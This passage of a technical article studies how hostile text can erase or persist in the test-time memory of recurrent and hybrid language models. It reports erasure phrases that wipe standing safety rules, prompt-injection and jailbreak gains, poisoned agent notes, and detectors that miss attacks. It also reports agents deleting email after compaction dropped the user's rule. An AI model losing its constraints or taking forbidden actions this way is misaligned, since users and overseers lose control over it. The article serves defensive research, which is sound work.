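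In a larger set of trials, one hostile phrase lowered the Mamba model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and a version of the same phrase with harmless wording still lowered it by 5.4. A request to forget therefore doesn't fully explain the drop, and ordinary text might erase some of the model's memory by accident.

Mamba-2 started even lower, at 0.12, and the original phrases had mixed effects on it. A targeted search of 95 inputs then found 37 that reduced its score to zero, meaning that accuracy fell from about 56% to chance or slightly below.

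Le Mercier and colleagues also tested two defensive instructions. One was a warning before the abstract to ignore any later request to forget. The other was a reminder, just before the questions, to remember the abstract with a given title. The averages below are for the Mamba model and are calculated from their results.

| Defensive instruction | Score without a hostile phrase | Average score with one |
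|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Warning before the abstract | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Reminder before the questions | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The early warning helped very little under attack and lowered the score when there was no attack. One likely reason is that the model held the warning in the same state that the hostile phrase overwrote. The reminder came after the phrase, so the phrase couldn't erase it. The reminder also named the abstract, which may have helped the model find what was left of the abstract in its state. That would explain why the reminder raised the score even without an attack.

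### Standing instructions

A warning like this is a standing instruction, which the user or developer gives once and expects to hold for the rest of the session. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that erasure could make an agent lose its safety constraints or forget access restrictions, but they didn't measure either.

Prohibitions may be especially easy to lose. If a user asks for a blue button, the later text will probably mention the button, and the memory will store it again. If the user says never to touch the payments folder and the model obeys, the later text may not mention the folder at all. Nothing then refreshes the instruction, although its key is rarely used, which may protect it from overwriting.

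Evidence of this difference comes from agents that store their history as text. When the history grows too long, these agents replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6.2% of the feature requirements but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The paper gives a similar explanation, which is that an agent can recover a requirement from the work it has already produced, but not a rule about how to behave.

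These losses affect what agents do. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was told to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing until the user told it to. It deleted email in none of 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary, and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the rule. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of losing rules from the effect of shortening the context. Agents lost control in 0% of cases when the summary kept the constraints and in 87% when it omitted them.

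These percentages don't carry over to Titans because a forget gate works differently from a summariser, but both may lack a way to distinguish safety rules from other content. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) points out that a summariser that treats all text alike shortens safety rules at the same rate as the text around them. A forget gate with a single value per token is even less selective, because it cannot shrink one stored item without shrinking the others.

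### How much attention can restore

A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with attention, which keeps a separate record of earlier tokens, so it may recover what the recurrent state has lost. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which about one layer in eight is attention, scored at least 0.99 with all seven of Le Mercier and colleagues' simple phrases. An input that they found by automated search reduced its score to zero. The same input also reduced the score of Pythia, which has no recurrent state, to zero, but three Transformers trained to follow instructions resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore regard this as a mixed failure, and it is weak evidence that erasure caused Jamba's collapse. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with a larger share of attention, resisted that input and six of the seven simple phrases. The seventh lowered its score from 0.89 to 0.68.

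Jamba did worse on a test of prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains new instructions for the model. Adding similar hostile phrases before the injected instruction raised the attack's success rate from 49% to 74%. The rate rose from 40% to 51% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama Transformer and fell from 27% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger increase for Jamba fits the idea that erasure helps an injected instruction take over. However, the models also differ in their training, and the phrases made the attack more successful even against the smaller Llama, which has no recurrent state to erase.

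Remembering an instruction and following it can depend on different parts of a hybrid model. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let models read a context, deleted either attention's record of it or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. In one task, the model had to look up a value in a small dictionary. In another, the context told it to answer only in a certain language.

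| Model | What it kept from the context | Correct look-ups | Answers in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Both | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Attention's record only | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Recurrent state only | 0% | 70% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Both | 100% | 96% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Attention's record only | 85% | 25% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Recurrent state only | 0% | 41% |

With only attention's record, the larger Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in 90% of trials, but it answered ordinary questions in that language just 1% of the time. Falcon-H1-34B is a partial exception, because attention alone preserved about a quarter of the behaviour.

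Deleting a whole state is unnatural and could have disrupted the models in other ways, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined attention's record of one context with the recurrent state from another. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer used the fact from the first context and the language from the second. This swap is closer to what happens when a hostile passage replaces an earlier state, and it suggests that the passage could also supply its own standing instructions. But the experiments covered languages and personas, and the results may not hold for safety rules, especially those also trained into the fixed weights.

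Attention also depends on the recurrent layers to determine what it retrieves. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, removed the earliest group of recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-9B and left all the attention layers in place. Accuracy on a look-up task fell from 100% to 1%. In another test, they used two prompts that asked about different keys. They took the output of a later recurrent group at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it while the model processed the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time.

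These results are compatible with the successful look-ups in the table. Zeng and colleagues removed or replaced what the recurrent layers compute, whereas Afendulev and colleagues deleted only what those layers had stored and let them process the question normally. So attention can probably recover an old fact after the recurrent layers' stored contents are erased, as long as those layers work properly when the question arrives.

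Attention can't correct the output of recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studied hybrids with two to eight such layers, and in four of these models, those layers could retrieve stored facts from their own memory.

Titans has less protection than these hybrids because it limits attention to the current segment or a sliding window, while their attention layers could access the whole context. Once an instruction is outside that range, the memory module may hold the only remaining copy. In the "memory as a context" version, attention also receives the memory's output, but that output can't include anything the memory has lost.

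One alternative is to store protective content outside the running memory. *Safin-1* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, saves snapshots of earlier recurrent states and adds a trained "Safety State" that the model can read at any token. The Safety State reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) by 42.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model and by 52.3% in a 35-billion-parameter one. New input doesn't overwrite the Safety State because it is a trained parameter, but for the same reason it can't store a rule that a user gives during the session.

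### The same gate for harmful and protective influence

Suppose a safety instruction causes a write to memory 500 tokens before a hostile passage causes one of equal size. With a constant forget gate α, no momentum and no overwriting, the instruction's write has (1 − α)⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of the hostile one from then on.

| Forget gate α | Instruction's weight relative to the hostile write | Tokens until the hostile write falls to 1% |
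|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 95% | 46,049 |
| 0.001 | 61% | 4,603 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 458 |

Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes the hostile write fade a hundred times faster, but it also erases almost all of the instruction before the hostile text arrives. Developers usually put safety instructions at the start of a session, so hostile text is nearly always newer, and stronger forgetting gives newer text relatively more influence. The hostile text's influence is shorter, but less of the instruction remains to counteract it during that time.

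## Following influence that leaves the memory before it fades

A forget gate only shrinks what is still in the memory. The model can read and use an old write before it fades. The result may return to the memory as a new write, or end up in generated text or slower weights, which the gate doesn't reach. A bound on the memory's weights doesn't limit the old write's influence in any of these cases. As before, formulas and worked numbers with no named source are derivations with invented settings.

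### Rewriting what the memory returns

The "memory as a context" version of Titans runs attention over each segment of text together with the vectors it retrieves from memory, then writes attention's output back into the memory. Behrouz and colleagues intend attention to select relevant old information and keep useless tokens out of the memory. If their equations are taken literally, the model writes back attention's output at the positions of the retrieved vectors as well as those of the new text. The gated version of Titans has no such loop within a layer, because its memory updates directly on the layer's input.

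A simplified model shows how this loop can cancel forgetting. Suppose that at each step the gate removes a fraction α of some old content, and rewriting adds back a fraction g of that content's size before the removal. Each step then multiplies the content's size by 1 − α + g, so after t steps it is (1 − α + g)^t times its original size. The content fades only if g is below α. The table uses α = 0.01.

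| Fraction rewritten, g | Retained per step | Half-life in steps | Left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 138 | 8.2% |
| 0.009 | 0.999 | 693 | 61% |
| 0.010 | 1.000 | does not fade | 100% |
| 0.012 | 1.002 | grows | 272% |

Rewriting 0.5% per step doubles the half-life, and rewriting 1% stops the fading. The gate still removes 1% at every step in both cases, so a log of its values would look the same as one from a memory without the loop. This is the simplest form of the small-gain condition mentioned earlier.

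The loop runs once per segment, but the gate acts on every token. With 100-token segments and α at 0.01, the gate removes 63% of the old content per segment. Rewriting would have to restore all of that in one pass to stop the fading, so longer segments make it harder for old content to sustain itself.

The simplified model also assumes that rewriting adds to what the memory holds, but Titans writes only in response to an error. If Titans tries to store exactly what a linear memory already returns for a key, the error is zero and the content keeps fading at the usual rate. Copying the content to a new key adds to the memory, because the memory doesn't yet return it for that key. Rewriting it under the same key adds to the memory only if something, such as normalisation, has enlarged the content between reading and rewriting.

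For example, suppose normalisation always restores the retrieved content to size 1, and the model stores it again under the same key at every token. The size m of the stored content settles where the gate's removal, αm, equals the new write, 2θ(1 − m). This gives

m = 2θ / (α + 2θ)

With α = 0.01 and θ = 0.005, half of the content remains indefinitely. If only one token in ten uses that key, about 9% remains.

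The published Titans experiments compare the accuracy of the different versions but don't measure how much retrieved content returns to the memory, so g for a trained model is unknown. Attention may filter out most irrelevant old content, but it learned to do so on ordinary text, and hostile text can be written to look relevant.

### Influence carried by generated text

An answer affected by the memory stays in the conversation even if the memory later fades or resets. Feng and colleagues provide evidence of this from the attack sessions described earlier, in which a model updated an adapter on eleven hostile messages before it answered a harmful request. For Qwen3-8B, they took transcripts from sessions with updates off and on, and combined each with either the initial adapter or the adapted one. They also made the final request with no transcript. The table shows the percentage of requests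 that led to harmful compliance.

| Transcript | Greedy, initial adapter | Greedy, adapted | Best of ten, initial adapter | Best of ten, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the session with updates off | 59% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| From the session with updates on | 60% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 5% | 35% |

With the adapter restored to its initial state, the transcript from the updating session still gave 80% best-of-ten compliance, compared with 67% for the other transcript. The weights and the user's messages are the same in both cases, so the model's own earlier answers must account for the difference. Restoring the adapter therefore didn't remove all the effects of the updates.

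This evidence is limited because greedy compliance rose by only one point and Feng and colleagues ran the exchange on a single model. With 100 sessions, a difference of 13 points is about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. The exchange also doesn't show why the transcript mattered. The updating model may have complied with more of the earlier, milder requests, which would make a refusal at the end less consistent with the conversation, but this is a guess.

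The comparison without a transcript isolates the effect of the weights. Best-of-ten compliance was 35% with the adapted state and 5% with the initial state, so the updates could affect the answer without the conversation. But in normal use this system always has a transcript, and with one present the adapted state added only 4 or 5 points, so the 30-point difference doesn't show how much the weights contribute in a real session.

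The relative importance of text and weights also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In the best-of-ten test, replacing both the transcript and the adapter raised compliance by 18 points. The transcript accounts for 13 or 14 of these, depending on which is replaced first. In the greedy test, it accounts for 1 or 7 of 14 points.

Like the main experiment, these comparisons don't measure fading. The transcript doesn't decay while attention can reach it, but the exchange doesn't show whether the transcript's effect would weaken after many harmless messages.

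Titans could make this route more persistent. Feng and colleagues' system never trained the adapter on the model's answers, so altered answers couldn't change the weights. A Titans memory processes the model's tokens as well as the user's, so an answer shaped by an old write causes new writes, which haven't yet decayed. Even after the memory is reset, the model stores the altered answers again if it rereads the conversation.

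Agents that keep notes can carry text into later tasks or pass it to other agents. *Forget to Improve* (2026) examined a store of notes that were kept or dropped according to a score. When the score measured only usefulness, injection attacks succeeded about 80% of the time, no less often than when the agent kept everything. Penalising notes of doubtful origin reduced the success rate to zero for up to fifteen poisoned notes. In a simulated group of agents, the same penalty cut the share of poisoned notes that agents forwarded from 73% to 3%. These notes are text, not weights, but the result shows that forgetting the least useful content may not remove harmful content.

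### Moving content into slower weights

Some newer designs deliberately move content out of fast memory so that it lasts longer. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, present one as a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks damages performance on old ones. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, give the details. Their "continuum memory system" is a chain of small networks, or blocks, that update at different intervals. A block with an interval of C steps collects gradients over those steps and then applies them together:

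W_new = W_old − Σ θ_t f(W; x_t)

Here W is the block's weights, θ_t is the write strength, and f is usually the gradient of the prediction error.

In this rule, the step count determines when a block updates, and the gradients determine how much each input contributes. The rule doesn't select content by whether it is true, useful or safe. It also has no forget gate. A developer could choose an optimiser with weight decay for f, but the design doesn't require one. Later updates can still overwrite old content, and in one variant each block returns to a learned starting state when its context ends.

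Behrouz and colleagues also describe a loop between blocks. When one block loses some knowledge, another may still hold it, and training the blocks' starting states can pass it back. They count this as an advantage because it makes important knowledge hard to lose. But the mechanism they describe doesn't distinguish important knowledge from harmful content, so it could restore either.

Their full model, Hope, puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. The slower blocks receive the fast memory's output, so an old write can affect their updates whenever the fast memory returns it. Suppose a fraction q of what remains of a write moves to a slower block T tokens after the write, and the slower block doesn't decay. The amount stored there is

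q(1 − α)^T

With α = 0.01, q = 0.1 and T = 100, the slower block receives 3.7% of the original write. The fast copy is larger at first but falls below the slower one about 229 tokens after the transfer. If the transfer happens at 500 tokens instead, the slower block receives only 0.07%. Fast forgetting therefore limits how much is transferred but doesn't affect the transferred copy afterwards.

Hope also changes the forget gate, computing it with a memory that updates at run time instead of the fixed layers that the original Titans applies to the input. A hostile passage could therefore change how later text sets the gate. The gate also controls the decay of the memory that computes it, so if a passage drives the gate to zero for all later text, decay can't reverse the change, and only new writes could.

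A less extreme change would wear off, but slowly. Suppose a passage reduces the gate from 0.01 to 0.001 for later text, and this reduction fades at the rate set by the gate's current value. A write then takes about 240 tokens to lose half its size, compared with 69 at the normal setting. If the passage reduces the gate by 99%, the write takes about 460 tokens to halve. This calculation ignores new writes and assumes that the gate's trained behaviour stays intact. In practice that behaviour would decay too, so the gate might not return to its trained setting.

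### What sleep transfers

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an announcement from October 2026, presents a method that adds a separate phase for moving content to slower weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe how it works. Before a faster block is due to update, the model stops reading new input and takes these steps:

1. It computes the faster block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
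2. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block.
3. It trains only the new expert. The goal is for the model to behave as it did before, even with the faster block updated and that block's own added experts cleared.
4. It applies the update, clears the faster block's added experts and activates the new one.

Clearing part of a fast memory would normally remove some of its influence, but in the third step the new expert learns to restore the behaviour that would be lost. If hostile text has changed that behaviour, the expert should reproduce the change too.

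The model generates the training text itself, starting with samples from its state before the update. Another reward favours continuations that match the earlier model's meaning and wording. The model's own output therefore determines what each scheduled transfer contains. Behrouz and colleagues describe no check for harmful content at this stage.

Self-generated text may miss behaviour that appears only in response to a rare request. If one sample in 1,000 shows the behaviour, the chance of including it is 10% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000. This could matter for adapters like Feng and colleagues', where an adapted state without a transcript raised greedy compliance from 1% to 8% on its own session's request, but only to 2.1% on other sessions' requests. Sleep might fail to transfer such a narrow change, though nobody appears to have tested this.

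The slower blocks follow the same update rule as in *Nested Learning*, again with no forget gate. A new expert keeps its contents until its block is due to update. The model then trains an expert in a still slower block before clearing the first one, so clearing doesn't by itself end the influence of those contents. In the paper's example, a block that updates every 1,000 steps feeds one that updates every 10,000, so the faster block goes through ten transfers before the slower one updates.

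A second stage, called dreaming, does select content. The model generates practice texts about a task and keeps those with the largest gradients, along with a few random ones. In one experiment it kept 15 of the 60 texts it generated for each task. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of itself on each text it kept, and is rewarded for generating texts that improve the copy's performance on the task. Selection therefore depends partly on gradient size, which is close to a measure of surprise, and partly on usefulness.

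In a test of learning facts from a single passage, the full method answered 48.9% of questions correctly. Removing the gradient-based selection lowered this to 47.1%, and removing dreaming lowered it to 35.7%, so surprise-based selection contributed little compared with dreaming as a whole. The usefulness reward wouldn't necessarily filter out a false passage. If the questions and expected answers come from the passage, a model that learns its false claims gets a higher score.

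Both papers show that slower weights can preserve ordinary content. In *Nested Learning*, a version of Hope with three added memory levels learned to translate two unfamiliar languages in sequence and came close to the results of ordinary in-context learning on each language separately. The sleep paper reports that Titans and Hope performed similarly on BABILong up to about a million tokens. Beyond that length, Titans deteriorated sharply, while Hope remained stable up to ten million. These scores required fine-tuning on the benchmark.

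Neither paper tests harmful content. Their experiments cover text classification, translation, long documents, language modelling, mathematics and factual questions. No one seems to have published measurements of how much hostile content moves from a fast memory to slower weights, or how long it lasts there.

The closest related work is *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), which studies models that use surprise to choose what to learn from a stream containing false claims. Its benchmark mixes true facts about invented people with lies about both known and unknown subjects. In addition to surprise, its system requires an external verifier to approve a claim and uses a statistical test to detect damage to old knowledge, so that it can reverse a bad update. But the system stores what it learns in an adapter, so the paper doesn't test transfer between fast and slow weights.

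## Constraining a memory and testing how fast influence fades

A developer who doesn't want to rely on trained gates can build limits into the memory. The main options are a minimum value for the forget gate, caps on each write and on momentum, decay towards the trained state M_0, and screening of text before the memory stores it. The published evidence on these options comes mostly from related designs, not from Titans. Formulas and worked numbers with no named source are derivations with invented settings.

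### A floor under the forget gate

The simplest way to set a floor is to replace the gate's usual output σ(z) with

α = a + (1 − a)σ(z)

so that α never falls below a, whatever number z the model computes from the text. In a single linear memory that meets the conditions derived earlier, the gap between two runs then shrinks by at least a fraction a per token.

The floor applies to wanted content too. As Lim and Yoon note, keeping a fraction ρ of a stored value for L steps requires keeping at least ρ^(1/L) of it per step. With a floor of 0.001, less than 10% of any write remains after about 2,300 tokens, unless momentum or rewriting helps preserve it. The developer should set the floor before outer-loop training, so that training can adapt the rest of the model to it.

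A floor fails if another part of the update enlarges the memory faster than the gate shrinks it. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, found this problem in Gated DeltaNet-2, which has separate gates for erasing and writing. To erase, it reads old content along one direction and subtracts it along a slightly different one, which can enlarge the memory. In their constructed example, two keys alternate, the decay removes 1% at every step, and nothing is written after the first token. The memory still grows by about 3.8% per token and doubles every 19 tokens. Preventing growth here would take a floor of about 0.046, which gives a half-life of only 15 tokens.

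The problem also occurs in training. Three of eight pretraining runs of Gated DeltaNet-2 on 64,000-token sequences broke down numerically, and one run that finished had a memory entry above 10³⁶ at some point during training. The linear form of Titans doesn't have this fault because it reads and subtracts along the same key. A deep memory can still enlarge a gap, for the reason derived earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also tested D-Clip, a method from a blog post by Jianlin Su. It acts as a moving gate floor, forcing enough decay at each token to cancel any growth that the erasing step could cause. The table compares average scores on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts.

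| Text length | Recurrent model | With D-Clip | Hybrid model | With D-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 15.85 | 17.34 | 25.39 | 30.37 |
| 64,000 tokens | 12.95 | 11.94 | 15.50 | 18.65 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.82 | 7.02 | 8.57 | 8.85 |

Forcing more decay improved retrieval in five of the six comparisons. But the scores are low, each comes from one training run, and the baseline was an unstable model. These results don't show that a floor on decay would do little harm to retrieval in a memory that already works well.

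### Caps on writes and momentum

A write cap scales down any write θ_t g_t whose norm exceeds c. Unlike the Huber loss, it also limits writes that are large because the write strength is large or because a deep memory's output is very sensitive to its weights. The cap can require little computation because, for one token, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so its norm is the product of their lengths.

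Like the Huber loss, the cap slows legitimate corrections and does little against repetition.

A momentum cap η_max limits how much of each update carries over to the next, so the total weight of a single write can't exceed 1/(1 − η_max) times its original size. The cap has a drawback in tasks like X-Maze, where Waide and Lieck found η near 0.95 in every successful run with momentum. With their example forget gate of 0.3, lowering η to 0.9 would reduce an instruction's weight after 21 updates from 1.29 to 0.49. A model trained under the cap could compensate by forgetting less, so the forget gate also needs a minimum value.

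Together, the floor and the two caps limit the size of everything the memory has written. Assume that S starts at zero. Each step keeps at most η_max of it and adds at most c, so

‖S_t‖ ≤ c / (1 − η_max)

Now let U_t be the part of the memory that comes from writes, leaving out what remains of M_0. The gate keeps at most 1 − a of it per step and the update adds S_t, so

‖U_t‖ ≤ (1 − a)‖U_{t−1}‖ + c / (1 − η_max)

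Starting from zero, U can therefore never exceed

c / [a(1 − η_max)]

With c = 0.01 and η_max = 0.9, the limit is 100 for a floor of 0.001 and 10 for a floor of 0.01. The developer would have to compare these limits with the norm of M_0. If that norm is 20, a limit of 100 lets the accumulated writes grow to five times the size of the trained state.

This derivation requires no assumption about the gradients, because the program enforces the cap, so it also covers deep memories. But it only bounds the memory's size, and a bounded memory can still stop learning, as the two-weight memory did after one odd token.

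Text can reach the limit only if its writes stay at full size and point in the same direction. At a = 0.001, 200 tokens of such writes would reach 17, and reaching 90 would take about 2,300 tokens. Full-size writes in independent random directions would typically add up to only about 2.2. An attacker can align the writes by repeating a message, but the writes shrink as the memory starts to predict it. Ordinary use should therefore stay far below the limit.

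If the only goal were to bound the size of the weights, clipping their size after every update would be more direct. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists this among earlier methods for controlling drift.

This kind of clipping bounds the memory even if the gate never forgets anything, so the bound doesn't show how long an old write lasts.

### The conflict with long recall

Suppose a memory has to keep 10% of a write after two million tokens, without help from momentum or rewriting. The kept fractions must then multiply to at least 0.1, which requires an average α of at most

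−ln(0.1) / 2,000,000 ≈ 0.00000115

The floor can't be higher than this average. The table shows the effect on the size limit, again with c = 0.01 and η_max = 0.9.

| Gate floor a | Half-life in tokens at the floor | Limit on accumulated writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 1,000 |
| 0.00000115 | about 602,000 | about 87,000 |

At the lowest floor, the memory is still provably bounded, but a limit of 87,000 is too loose to be reassuring. To bring the limit back to 100, the developer would have to shrink the write cap by a factor of about 870, which would also weaken useful writes. Momentum helps only a little. With η at 0.9, a write builds up to nearly ten times its original size, so the average α could be twice as high, which would lower the limit to about 43,000.

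This is a concrete case of the trade-off that Song proves for contracting models in general. A different update rule can improve the size limit, though. Zhang and colleagues' redesigned memory, Stable Gated DeltaNet-2, erases along the same direction it reads, and its main write replaces old content in that direction instead of piling up on top of it. An additional write is allowed only to the extent that the memory is also decaying. If every value vector has a norm of at most V and the memory starts at zero, they prove that after T tokens

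‖S_T‖ ≤ V√(3T/2)

where S is the memory itself. This needs no gate floor. After two million tokens the limit is about 1,700V, whereas their bound for uniform decay would give roughly 780,000V at the lowest floor in the table.

The improvement is only in size. An old write stays in this memory indefinitely if the decay is negligible and no later key overlaps with its key.

### Decaying towards the trained state

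Instead of shrinking the whole memory towards zero, a developer can shrink only its difference from M_0, as *ParaTTT* does:

M_t = M_0 + (1 − α_t)(M_{t−1} − M_0) + S_t

The size limit derived above then applies to the memory's whole distance from its trained state, so it directly limits drift in the weights. The next table repeats the earlier example of one odd write half the size of M_0 and at right angles to it, with α at 0.01 and no later writes. Distances are fractions of the norm of M_0.

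| Tokens after the write | Distance from M_0, decay to zero | Distance from M_0, decay to M_0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

This change also repairs the two-weight memory that an odd token had switched off permanently. Its weights fall to about −0.53, as before, but decay now pulls them back towards their starting value of 0.5. They become positive again after 72 tokens, the unit starts learning, and the two runs converge. The repair works because the unit was active in M_0. This example doesn't prove the same for deep memories in general.

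Useful adaptation still fades at the same rate, so this choice doesn't ease the conflict with long recall. It also requires a trained state worth returning to, and the rest of the model must be trained with the new rule.

The decay target must stay fixed. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) compares several targets, which it calls anchors, for weights that a model updates while processing a scene. One anchor is fixed and acts much like weight decay. Another is reset to the current weights at the start of each chunk, and a third moves gradually towards them.

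Resetting the anchor makes old writes permanent. Whatever remains of a write at the end of a chunk becomes part of the next anchor, and decay then preserves it. A gradually moving anchor has a milder form of the same problem. If the memory moves a fraction α towards the anchor at each token while the anchor moves a fraction γ towards the memory, a write never fades below

γ / (α + γ)

of its original size. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, 9% of it stays for good. Moving anchors may well suit a system that should keep what it learns, but they give up the guarantee that early input fades.

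### Sparse updates

Interference is part of the reason to keep forgetting weak, because almost every write to a dense memory disturbs older content a little. Waide and Lieck suspect that interference ended recall in their longest tests, and suggest using memories that change only a few entries at a time.

Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, built a model for robot control and similar tasks that works this way. Each layer has a set of memory slots. After each segment of input, the model updates only the slot that has gone longest without an update, and every other slot keeps its content exactly. It fills empty slots first. After that, it blends new content into the oldest slot:

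new slot = λ × new content + (1 − λ) × old slot

With N slots and segments of L steps, each slot changes once every N × L steps, so the half-life of its content is

N × L × ln 2 / [−ln(1 − λ)]

With 50 slots, segments of 10 steps and λ = 0.1, this is about 3,300 steps. If every segment changed every slot, it would be 66 steps.

In a test that required remembering a cue from the start of a corridor, the model succeeded every time in corridors of up to a million steps, although it read only ten steps at a time. The half-life formula can't explain this result at moderate values of λ. With the settings above, the model would blend new content into the cue's slot 2,000 times, leaving about 10⁻⁹² of the original. Either λ was very close to zero or the model kept rewriting the cue. Rewriting is plausible because ELMUR computes a slot's new content partly from what the slot already holds. Cherepanov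 and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative lower bound.

They don't test harmful input, but the mechanism has no way to treat it differently. The model chooses a slot by its age, so a slot with a hostile instruction gets the same protection from interference as one with a useful fact, and rewriting could preserve either. If the new content is bounded in size, the slots provably are too, even when λ is zero and a full memory never changes again.

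Sparse updates do limit sudden erasure. A hostile passage that fits in one segment can change only one slot per layer, so it can't wipe a whole layer as the six-token input did in Mamba. With 50 slots, an attacker would have to control 50 segments in a row to reach them all.

### Screening text before the memory stores it

Screening is meant to keep hostile text out of the memory, so useful content doesn't have to fade. Feng and colleagues tested it on the hostile conversations described earlier. They ran Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model that labels unsafe text, on each of the first eleven messages and ended the session at the first message labelled unsafe. It flagged all 100 conversations before the final harmful request.

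On average, the first flag came at message 6.56, after the system had already trained on five or six messages. Feng and colleagues' system discards its adapter when the session ends, which removes the effect of that training. A memory that continues across sessions would need to be restored from a copy saved before the conversation, including the leftover update S.

The perfect score also covers only hostile conversations that nobody had designed to get past this screen. A developer would need to know how often the screen blocks harmless text, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. An attacker who knows about the screen could use milder wording, though that may weaken the attack. Updates did not consistently help Feng and colleagues' two other kinds of attack, whose early messages avoided explicit harmful requests.

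Checking the weights after an update worked much worse. Feng and colleagues' detector measures whether an update makes a fixed set of harmful answers more predictable. It flagged none of the 100 attacks on Qwen3-8B when applied to the total change over a session, although 73 of them had succeeded. It flagged 80% of the attacks when applied after each update, but also 81% of 400 harmless conversations. A likely reason is that the adapted weights mainly affected the request from their own session, which the fixed set of answers didn't cover.

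To block a passage from a Titans memory, the program should leave both M and S unchanged for the whole passage. Setting only the write strength to zero isn't enough, because the passage's tokens would still set the forget gate and could erase older content. Even with M and S unchanged, attention can still read the passage and influence an answer that the memory later stores.

### Forgetting selected records

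Agents that store memories as separate text records can forget some and keep others. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) give each record a weight between 0 and 1. This weight multiplies the record's score when the agent searches its memory, so a record with a low weight rarely comes up.

Between tasks, the system adds a little random noise to the vector that represents each record and measures how the record responds. Records that score well below average become suspicious. Their weights then decay at the rate

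λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − u)

where s is the level of suspicion, u measures how useful and reliable the record has been, and λ₀ and k are constants. Stable, useful records regain weight instead.

Liu and colleagues report that this reduced the success of backdoor attacks by over 95%. In these attacks, a trigger phrase makes the agent retrieve a poisoned record. Accuracy on harmless tasks improved by up to 25% compared with no defence. A single forget gate can't separate content in this way.

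The method assumes that only a small share of the records are poisoned. Suppose that all harmless records have the same score, all poisoned ones share a lower score, and the system flags anything more than z standard deviations below the average. The system then misses the poisoned records once they make up at least 1/(1 + z²) of the memory, which is 20% for z = 2, because they pull down the average and widen the spread.

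The usefulness term is another weak point. With λ₀ = 0.1, k = 4 and full suspicion, a record with no history of usefulness falls to 0.7% of its weight after ten rounds, but one the agent has rated 0.9 for usefulness retains 61%. Liu and colleagues warn that agents can mistake harmful actions for successes and store them again, which could produce such a high rating.

A neural memory has no separate records to weigh, because many writes share the same weights. Dutta notes that the gates in Gated DeltaNet-2 don't depend on what the memory holds, because the model computes them from the incoming token alone. The gates in CARVE do depend on the stored content, so they could in principle learn to erase selectively. But stored hostile content could then influence the gates that are supposed to remove it.

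### A proposed paired test

None of these limits proves that influence fades in a full model, so a developer would have to measure it. The following test is a proposal, not a published method, though it is partly based on Feng and colleagues' matched sessions and Andrieu and colleagues' paired networks.

1. Start two copies of the model with the same M and S.
2. Give one copy a test passage and the other a neutral passage with the same number of tokens.
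3. Feed both copies the same later text, fixed in advance.
4. At set points, save each memory and use a disposable copy to answer questions, so that the questions don't change the running memory.
5. Record the gap in the weights, ‖M − M′‖, the gap in S, and the percentage of questions that the two copies answer differently.

The first measurement should wait until the passage has left every attention window. Some questions should be about the passage's subject, since Feng and colleagues' adapters had little effect on unrelated requests. A second version of the test could let each copy continue from its own answers, to also measure influence carried through generated text.

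The test should compare ordinary, unusual but harmless, and manipulative passages, all of the same length. The unusual harmless passages might include tables, code or text in a rare language. Without them, a developer couldn't tell whether manipulative passages had a lasting effect because of the manipulation or just because of their being unusual. Matching some passages by the total size of their writes to memory would also help.

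The program should log α, η and θ for every layer and head, and use them to predict how fast the gap should shrink. If the gap shrinks faster than predicted, later text is probably overwriting the passage, while slower shrinkage may mean that something is rewriting it. Zhang and colleagues used a replay that helps separate these effects. They let a model write normally for 64 tokens, then removed all later writes while keeping the recorded keys and gates. The memory faded in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention but kept growing in Gated DeltaNet-2, so new writes couldn't have caused the growth.

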